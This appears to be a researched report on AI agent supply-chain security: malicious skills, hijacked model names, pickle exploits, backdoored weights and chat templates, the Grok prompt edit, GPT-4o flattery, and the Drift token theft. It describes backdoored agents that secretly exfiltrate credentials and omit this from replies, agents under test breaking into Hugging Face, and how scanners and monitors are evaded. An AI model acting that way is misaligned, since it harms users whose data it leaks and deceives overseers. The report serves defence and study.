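*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack using skills that contain no malicious code. The skills described the attacker's goal in ordinary prose, disguised as company rules that the agent had to follow. The agent then wrote the harmful program itself while doing a routine task, so a scanner checking the sk-ill for suspicious code would find none.

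The researchers tested three agent frameworks and three models on 600 tasks. Average success rates ranged from 36% to 62% for stealing all the targeted data, and from 31% to 64% for running the attacker's commands. In the most vulnerable combinations, the rates reached 77.67% and 67.33%. Models trained more heavily to follow instructions were easier to deceive, which makes sense because the attack is presented as a set of rules.

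Two existing scanners detected up to 99.81% of comparison skills made with older methods, but none of the new ones. The researchers then used records of failed attacks to improve the skills automatically. This raised the success rate but made some skills easier to detect, and the scanners caught at most a third of them.

These success rates are higher than those Qu and colleagues reported, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and measures of success, so the difference does not show that prose is more effective than poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the user had already installed the skill. One of the models they tested was GPT-5.4 mini, a small version of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may be harder to deceive.

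### How ClawHub checks skills

OpenClaw responded to the malicious skills by adding automatic scanning to ClawHub. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February 2026. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub computes a hash of the whole bundle and looks it up in VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the bundle, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts.

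ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as harmless and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Suspicious skills remain available with a warning. ClawHub rescans every active skill daily in case it has changed, but a scan of the stored files would not reveal a change to an outside page like AIR's. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not match a virus signature and that a clean result does not prove a skill is safe.

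Attackers kept using the fake-prerequisite method after scanning began. Unit 42 describes an account that, on 17 May, published two skills for users of TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Both contained the same malicious setup step, but ClawHub had labelled one "Pass" and the other "Review".

### Why the scanners disagree

*After the Party* (2026) examined 61,990 ClawHub skills that had results from all three of the registry's scanners. At least one scanner had flagged 24,148 of them (39%), but all three had flagged only 446. Blocking every flagged skill would remove over a third of the skills examined, while blocking only the 446 would let most of the suspicious ones through.

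The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub's final verdicts classed as malicious, whereas SkillSpector, which looks more at what a skill is allowed to do and what it discloses, had flagged only 6.8%. These percentages measure agreement with ClawHub's verdicts, which can be wrong.

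Scanners also differ widely in how many skills they flag. In *Context Matters* (2026), OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.93% of ClawHub skills and Cisco's flagged 16.74%. Both rates are far above the share that researchers have confirmed as malicious, so many of the warnings must be about legitimate skills that need broad access or contain accidental flaws. Users who see a warning on two out of five skills will probably learn to ignore it.

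It is also unclear how well scanners detect skills that change after publication. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly examined skills at a single point in time, so there is little evidence on how often a clean skill becomes malicious.

In the TrojanPony campaign, which was still under way in late November 2026, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular coding-agent skills since July. The copies installed a password stealer on Windows by running a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's file from the same folder. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR found one of the skills still listed on skills.sh with three passed security audits. GitHub no longer hosted the attacker's original account, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public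 repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks and 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had changed using a stolen GitHub token.

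## Model files replaced or rigged at their source

The imaginary retailer's main model runs on its provider's servers, but companies also download models and run them on their own machines. The retailer might use a small downloaded model to remove customers' names and addresses from emails before sending them to the hosted model, so that the full text stays inside the company. The obvious place to find such a model is Hugging Face, which has over three million open models on its site (Hugging Face, 2026). As with skills, their publishers may be strangers to the retailer.

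An attacker can put code in a model's files that runs when the retailer loads or starts the model. They can also take over the name of a model the retailer already trusts, so that the next download delivers a different model.

### What comes with the weights

A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Besides the weights, the repository holds configuration files, code and information for users, according to Unit 42. The configuration describes what kind of model the loading software should build. Some models also need their own Python code, which the loading software can download and run if the user allows it. A page called the model card describes the model and often explains how to start it.

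Checking only the weights misses some attacks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on malicious configuration files that trigger code while a model loads, even when the model file itself is unchanged.

### Pickle files and safetensors

Weights are only numbers, but opening a file of weights can run a program because many models are saved in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which the loading software carries out. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions can import a function and call it with arguments stored in the file. Developers use this to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run system commands with the same privileges as the program that loaded the model.

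Blocking only the harmful instructions is hard because legitimate models use some of the same functions. One experimental loader, PickleBall, permits only the functions that a particular kind of model should need. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a test in which PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of 252 harmless ones.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data, so the loading software has no code to run. GGUF, another common format, has a similar restriction.

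Newer models use pickle less. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with over 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models, though these included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025), the paper on the experimental loader, found pickle models in about 44.9% of repositories. That study also covered older repositories, so the difference does not show that the old pickle files are gone.

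If the retailer accepts only safetensors files, the weights cannot run code when they load, but a script elsewhere in the repository still can. Microsoft's collection of Hugging Face models for its Foundry platform therefore requires safetensors and also excludes models that need unreviewed code from their authors. The format does not show who made a model or how it behaves, so an attacker could upload one that leaves some customers' addresses in the text, or one with a backdoor, and it would load normally.

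Some formats other than pickle are also unsafe. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, can save a model together with the operations it performs, and some of these operations can read files or open network connections. Ali and Case tested four known attacks that misuse such operations. Of the four existing scanners they compared, two could not read the format, and the other two raised the same alarms for harmless models as for the attacks.

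### How an old name can deliver a new model

Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a name made up of the author's name and the model's name. Unit 42 found in 2025 that anyone could register an author's name again after the author had deleted the account. It calls the resulting attack model namespace reuse. For the retailer, it could happen like this:

1. The build pipeline fetches a model called "ClearMail/redactor" whenever it builds the support agent.
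2. ClearMail, a small software company, deletes its Hugging Face account. The model disappears and the pipeline reports an error.
3. An attacker registers the name ClearMail and uploads a model called redactor.
4. The pipeline works again, but it now fetches the attacker's model.

The error in the second step gives the engineers some warning. They would get none if another company had bought ClearMail and moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the pipeline would keep working. If ClearMail then deleted its old account, an attacker could register the name and upload a model called redactor. The redirect would stop, and the pipeline would receive the attacker's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this is less likely to arouse suspicion because the model stays available throughout.

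The npm flaw that Bloom Security found also came from trusting a name that could pass to a new owner.

### Unit 42's tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Companies can be exposed to this attack without visiting Hugging Face, because cloud providers offer its models in their own catalogues. Unit 42 searched the catalogue of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, for models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and found several that Google still listed as verified. The green check mark beside each model meant Google had confirmed that it would run on Vertex AI, not that the original author still controlled it.

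Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model under the old model name. The new model contained a reverse shell, code that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the dedicated container where it ran, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

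The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service through which a customer's programs use the model. Unit 42 describes this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. The researchers removed the harmful code from both models after the tests.

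Unit 42 also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site. It found references to abandoned names in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub. Some of these references were in documentation and example notebooks, and the retailer's coding agent could copy an old name from them into a new program.

### What the vendors have changed

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names, but an attacker who registers one between scans might escape notice because the account would exist again. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that Microsoft and Hugging Face also received warnings, but it mentions no change by either company.

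Microsoft has since adopted a safer way of obtaining models, at least for the collection it announced in 2026. It downloads the weights from Hugging Face once, checks them against the model card and stores them in Azure. If someone later takes over the author's name, customers still get the stored copy. Hugging Face's description of the collection does not mention Unit 42's findings or indicate whether older models in Microsoft's catalogue are handled the same way.

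The underlying problem seems to remain. Unit 42 published its findings in September 2025 and warned that any organisation fetching models by name alone was still at risk. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a general fix since.

The retailer can protect itself by pinning the model to one revision in the repository's history, whose identifier works like a content hash. After a takeover, the pipeline's download would fail instead of fetching the attacker's model. The retailer would need its own copy to keep the agent working. Unit 42 recommends storing one for important systems, after scanning and checking it.

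### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News. The retailer wanted a downloaded model for this same job. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, named Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) notes that the fake card differed by including instructions to download the repository and run a script, supposedly to start the model. The script contained fake training code to look genuine. On Windows, it also fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attackers could change that command without touching the repository,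 much as AIR changed the web page behind its test skill.

The command led to a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other machines. Before the program ran, the attackers' code requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's virus scanner to ignore the new file. On Mac and Linux computers, the attack failed without showing an error.

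Safetensors would not have prevented this attack, because the harmful code was in a script that users started themselves. A scan of the weights would not have found it either.

In under 18 hours, the repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". It found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Real users would be unlikely to have such uniform names. HiddenLayer has published no similar analysis of the downloads, so it is unclear how many were genuine.

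Even a genuine download did not necessarily infect a machine, because the user still had to run the script on a Windows computer. In a sandbox, HiddenLayer observed the malware sending data to the attackers' server, which confirms that the theft worked, but the company does not report how many machines were infected.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April and named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Their script was nearly identical and fetched its command from the same address. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed this account. The attackers had therefore probably been active for about two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed them. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

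### How common malicious models are

For a recent measurement, Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model and records what it does to the computer. ModelShield reports a model only if it records the model taking a harmful action, such as opening a connection that gives an outsider control.

| Where and when authors uploaded the models | Models scanned | Malicious | Judged to be real-world malware |
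|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 (0.039%) | 2 |
| Hugging Face, later scan up to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 (0.047%) | 2 |
| ModelScope, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Kaggle, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the main scan of Hugging Face, about one model in 2,560 was malicious, but Ali and Case judged only one in 52,500 to be real-world malware. Most of the others have names containing words such as "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Their creators were probably testing whether scanners would detect harmful code. These files can still run commands on the computer of anyone who loads them, but most had no downloads.

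One of the two real-world cases was presented as a version of the Qwen2 model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB and contained a reverse shell. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it. The second case collected information about the host computer and sent it to outside servers. It had no downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but it was still online in September 2026. Both repositories had "test" or "testing" in their names, so even these may not have been serious attempts to reach victims.

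The measured rate is probably too low. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and checked all 565 models that any of them flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had found only five of these. The rate in that sample was about one in 1,250, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate. ModelShield also runs only on Linux, so it misses attacks on Windows computers, and it does not look for backdoors that change a model's answers.

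In the same check, 557 of the 565 flagged models (98.6%) were harmless, which shows how unreliable scanner warnings are. Qin and colleagues found the same problem with Hugging Face's own labels. In their sample of popular new repositories, they classed as benign 21 files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe".

Scanners also miss real attacks. At the time of the main scan, Hugging Face had fully flagged only six of ModelShield's 41 malicious models and partly flagged one more. This result probably understates how well its scanners catch ordinary malware, because many of the 41 models were designed specifically to get past such tools.

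Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged and found that open-source projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%). Many of these models may well be harmless, given the rate of false alarms. More worryingly, in the recurring code patterns for loading models, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from. A project that fetches a model by name without this check would not detect a takeover like the ones Unit 42 demonstrated.

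### Hosted models after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered any public model, dataset or hosted application. Hugging Face also said it had "verified" that its own container images and software packages were clean. The statement about models is weaker because it does not say that Hugging Face checked every file. A company that recorded the hashes of its models before July can check whether the current files still match.

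## Model updates that change what the agent does

A matching hash proves that a model file is the one its publisher released, but not what the publisher trained the model to do. An update can redirect an agent without running hostile code on the company's machines, because the agent acts on its model's output. This can happen when a publisher releases new weights, when someone edits the text that surrounds every request to the model, or when a provider points an existing model name at a different model.

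### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that its output comes closer to a set of examples. Many specialised models on sites like Hugging Face are made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The result may be a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the user loads with the original model.

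An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. These examples contain a trigger and show the model doing something harmful. The other examples have no trigger and show normal behaviour, so the model learns to do harm only when the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a learned conditional instruction. The instruction exists only as a pattern in the weights, so a malware scanner has no code to find. Anthropic showed in 2024 that backdoored models, or "sleeper agents", could keep their hidden behaviour through several kinds of safety training.

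A backdoored agent can do harm with its tools, whereas a backdoored chatbot can only write harmful text. Suppose the retailer ran its support agent on a stranger's fine-tuned model. A trigger could make the model look up other customers' orders and put their details into a web search. The agent framework would run both steps because they would look like ordinary tool calls. The trigger can also come from someone other than the user. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers triggers in anything the agent observes, including web pages and tool output, so an attacker could activate the backdoor in the retailer's agent by sending it an email.

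### The study of 250 poisoned documents

An attacker who cannot train the model might still get poisoned text into its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. It was a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

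Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

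The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

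The study's backdoors made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than choosing a tool and sending it a customer's records. The study left agent backdoors to future work, so it does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal data. It also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text.

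### Agents trained to leak data

Two 2026 studies built agents that leak data. In both, the attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model, so the results apply to models from untrusted publishers rather than to poisoned web pages.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used a date as the trigger. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two copies of each. In one copy, the system date was before 2026 and the agent did only what the user asked. In the other, the date was in 2026 and the agent also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both copies and never mentioned the upload.

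The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. The resulting agents attempted the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. In the main test, the agents never mentioned the upload to the user. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning caused the agents to leave it out.

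A company that tested such an agent in December 2025 would have seen only its normal behaviour. The agent would then have started leaking in January without any update. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning, because the larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks.

Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the training data in 161 runs. Training never produced the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually did with about 1,000 or more. The earlier study used 250 documents, possibly fewer because writing gibberish is easier to learn than using a tool, but the two studies trained their models differently. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also leaked without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect.

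Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used ordinary topic words as backdoor triggers. One was donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug that carers might well mention to a medical assistant. When the word appeared, the agent read the user's stored details, encoded them and put them into a web address that looked like a documentation search but led to the attacker's server. Across three models and three subject areas, the triggers worked in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. With a single trigger word, about 1% of unrelated queries also set off the backdoor. Requiring two or more words together cut this to 0.3% or less.

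The attacker's server could also reply with text that made the agent ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation could reveal almost eight of ten personal details. They calculated this from the success rates of the separate steps and assumed that the user keeps answering, so they treat it as an upper bound. Stealing details already in the agent's memory doesn't require the user to keep answering, but the agent must be able to read stored data and contact any outside server.

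A company cannot rely on fine-tuning the model again on its own clean data to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful tool use survived such training.

### No known theft through backdoored weights

No public investigation has traced a theft of company data to backdoored weights. In the thefts described so far, from LiteLLM to agent-framework, the attackers used ordinary malicious code. This is probably easier for criminals, because ordinary malicious code works on any machine that runs it, while a backdoored model works only if the victim gives it both tools and valuable data.

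The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A leak like the one in SilentCall would appear in the logs as a command from a trusted agent, and investigators might blame prompt injection. Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face did not look for such backdoors.

### Looking for a backdoor before using a model

Since ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover it from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and when given only the markers that normally open a conversation, they often write out fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases from this output and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the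 exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a hosted model.

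The scanner may miss triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The medical and streaming topics that Zhang and Pei used might be equally hard to recover.

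Other researchers compare an updated model's weights with those of the original. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code for web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that sent the requests to a different server. A script listed the words that the fine-tuning had affected most, and GPT-6 Astra compared this one-page list with a description of what the update was supposed to do. A supplier may have good reasons to change a server address, and when the description allowed this change, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

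The method detected none of the 48 adapters. These adapters left the most informative part of the model unchanged, so half of the one-page list was empty. The method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a server's name, a disguise a criminal might well use. Running the old and new models on six sample tasks and comparing their word probabilities worked better. From that comparison, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters without knowing the trigger.

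| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-response backdoors | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut's weight comparison, fully fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut's weight comparison, adapters | 0 of 48 | Not comparable |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), before a correction | All | 2 of 6 |
| The same detector, after the correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
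| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), first test | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked "suspicious" |

Only Bulut tested enough clean models to measure false alarms precisely. At the measured rate of 2.2%, a site that checked 10,000 harmless updates would have to investigate about 220 of them. The corrected detector in the table at first mistook models trained at a different speed for backdoored ones. A detector that works on its developers' own models may therefore fail on models trained by others. Bulut also did not test the method against an attacker who knew it and tried to evade it.

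Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect the harmful commands themselves. A small program rated how suspicious each command was before the agent ran it, and a language model then judged whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. This monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At 10,000 commands a day, that would mean about 170 false alarms. All the harmful commands in the test were copies of the same upload, so the perfect detection rate may not apply to other kinds of theft, such as data hidden in a search request.

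### Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker can give a downloaded model a backdoor without training it. Language models process a single stream of text, so for every request a small program called a chat template converts the conversation into that form and marks what the company, the user and the model wrote. Many people download models in the GGUF format, which avoids the dangers of pickle but stores the template in the same file as the weights.

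In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. The new lines checked the latest message for a trigger phrase. If they found it, they placed the attacker's instructions before the company's system prompt, where models give instructions the most weight. Otherwise the template produced exactly the same text as before. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the instructions after the system prompt.

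Across 18 models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, because the hidden instructions told the models to give plausible wrong answers. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed.

Fogel and colleagues then tested an agent that shops on the web. They chose a trigger that occurs naturally on checkout pages, the words "Card Number" and "CVV". In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, email, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached a checkout page, it sent nothing. In another test, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so but also inserted a link to the attacker's script, which stole login data from people who opened the application.

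These demonstrations involved only a few trials each, but the researchers also ran larger tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks for testing prompt injection, two of three models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%. It often reached its output limit while still reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task, rather than recognising the attack. A higher output limit might therefore have made it more vulnerable.

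Most defences against prompt injection had almost no effect, because they check or mark outside content, whereas this attack's instructions arrive with the system prompt. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but that model could then no longer complete any ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the poisoned files that the researchers uploaded. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running downloaded models, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out. Checking templates looks feasible because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 used only 3,130 different templates. The retailer could compare its model's template with the original developer's and have an engineer read any differences. A hash of the weights alone would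 not reveal a changed template.

### The change to Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Someone inside a provider can also change a model's instructions for all its users at once. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the version that answers posts on X, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

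xAI said that the person who made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, but did not name them. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

This was a failure of integrity, meaning that someone altered what the system did, and xAI did not report any data leak. But an edited system prompt could tell an agent with email access to send copies of messages elsewhere. Users noticed Grok's strange replies within hours because they were public, whereas the retailer's customers would not see an extra copy of an email. Pinning the model to a snapshot would not prevent a prompt edit, because the weights would stay the same.

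### When a hosted model changes

A provider can also replace the weights behind a model alias, usually to improve the model. The best-known update of this kind to go wrong, which involved no attacker, was to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

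OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway.

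A support agent with the same fault might agree that a customer deserved a refund because the customer sounded certain. As with OpenAI's image fix in September 2026, the retailer could detect the change only through its own tests. Using a snapshot name would let its engineers run those tests before switching.

Those tests should include prompt injection, because a new version may be better at its job but more likely to follow planted instructions. Controlled comparisons of successive snapshots of the same hosted model appear to be scarce, so the closest evidence comes from comparisons between different models. In the pilot for the ClawHub study, gpt-4o refused some attacks that the smaller gpt-4o-mini carried out, so the more capable model was safer. Fogel and colleagues found the opposite for chat templates, where models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to hijack, though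 they do not claim that one caused the other. A company therefore cannot infer a new version's resistance to prompt injection from its general ability.

The retailer could plant harmless test instructions in a large set of old emails and run both versions on them with the same tools. The set needs to be large because small differences can arise by chance. If the old version followed one of 200 planted instructions and the new version followed five, that would be weak evidence of a change, since two equally resistant versions would show a gap at least that large about one time in five.

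## What data a compromised component can reach through an agent

The data an attacker can read depends on which component they control and where it runs. A backdoored model can act only through the tools that the agent framework runs for it. Malicious code in a package can copy the keys those tools use, and those keys may also give access to systems that the agent never used.

### What each part of the support agent can read

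When a customer writes about a broken kettle, the model receives the email, the customer's order and perhaps a page of refund rules, but not the database password. A backdoored model could request other customers' orders, but only those the search tool lets it retrieve. A malicious package inside the agent's framework could read the password and connect to the database directly.

| Compromised part | What an attacker could read through it |
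|---|---|
| Any package that runs inside the framework | Environment variables, the database password, the payment key, the mailbox token, and every email and order the agent handles |
| Model gateway | The keys for all model providers, every prompt and reply, and any stored logs |
| Model | The text of each prompt, and whatever the agent's tools return |
| Warranty skill | The same as the model, plus any files its scripts can open |
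| The carrier's tool server | Tracking numbers, and anything else the model sends with them |
| Build pipeline | Source code, and the credentials for putting new versions into service |
| Coding agent on an engineer's laptop | The engineer's files and saved logins |

Logs can make a short attack much worse. If the gateway keeps six months of prompts so that engineers can investigate complaints, malicious code that runs for a minute could copy six months of customer emails.

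Separating the parts reduces what each one exposes. If the gateway runs on its own machine, the framework needs only a virtual key for it. A thief who copied the virtual key could run up the retailer's model bill until the engineers cancelled that key, but would not have the providers' real keys.

A stolen key also lets a thief bypass any limits in the agent's own code. Suppose the framework blocks refunds above $100. A hijacked model could not exceed that limit, because its refunds pass through the framework, but a thief with the payment key could send a larger refund from another computer unless the payment provider also enforced a limit.

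Credentials also turn up in places where nobody meant to store them. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for tool servers, whose documentation often recommends putting credentials there. About 28% of the leaks in GitGuardian's study began outside code repositories, for example in Slack and support tools. If an engineer pasted a password into a support ticket, an agent that looks up old tickets may retrieve it.

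### Delegated access tokens

The support agent can read the retailer's mailbox without the mailbox password. An engineer logs in to the email service and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues a delegated access token, a credential that lets a program act on someone's behalf. Most services use a standard called OAuth for this. The access token usually expires soon, but the service may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the engineer for approval again.

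Unless the company has set further restrictions, the service accepts a token from anyone who presents it. The thief needs no password or second login factor, because the engineer already completed those steps. The thief can reach only what the permissions approved by the engineer allow. A token for the support mailbox exposes customers' complaints, while a token for all company mail and files could also expose salaries and contracts.

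A supplier of AI tools may hold tokens for hundreds of companies, so an attacker who breaks into that one supplier can reach all of them.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, answers visitors on company websites. Many Salesloft customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises a Mandiant investigation, which found that the attacker downloaded code from Salesloft's GitHub account and added a guest user between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift.

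From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

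The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the theft from its own account. The attacker first logged in on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August studying how Cloudflare organised its support records. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

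The stolen text included customers' contact details and everything they had written to support, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted credentials into their messages, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them.

Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, about five months after the earliest suspicious activity Mandiant identified. Cloudflare learned it was affected on 23 August and notified its customers on 2 September. A customer who had sent Cloudflare a password got no warning until 16 days after the theft.

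Salesloft also underestimated the theft, initially saying that it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had received no notice but found one exposed mailbox when it checked its systems. Its Salesforce data was unaffected.

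At Okta, which sells login systems, the attacker had a stolen token but got no data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses, which blocked the attacker's attempts. This restriction would not have helped if the requests had come from Drift's own servers, whose addresses Okta had to allow.

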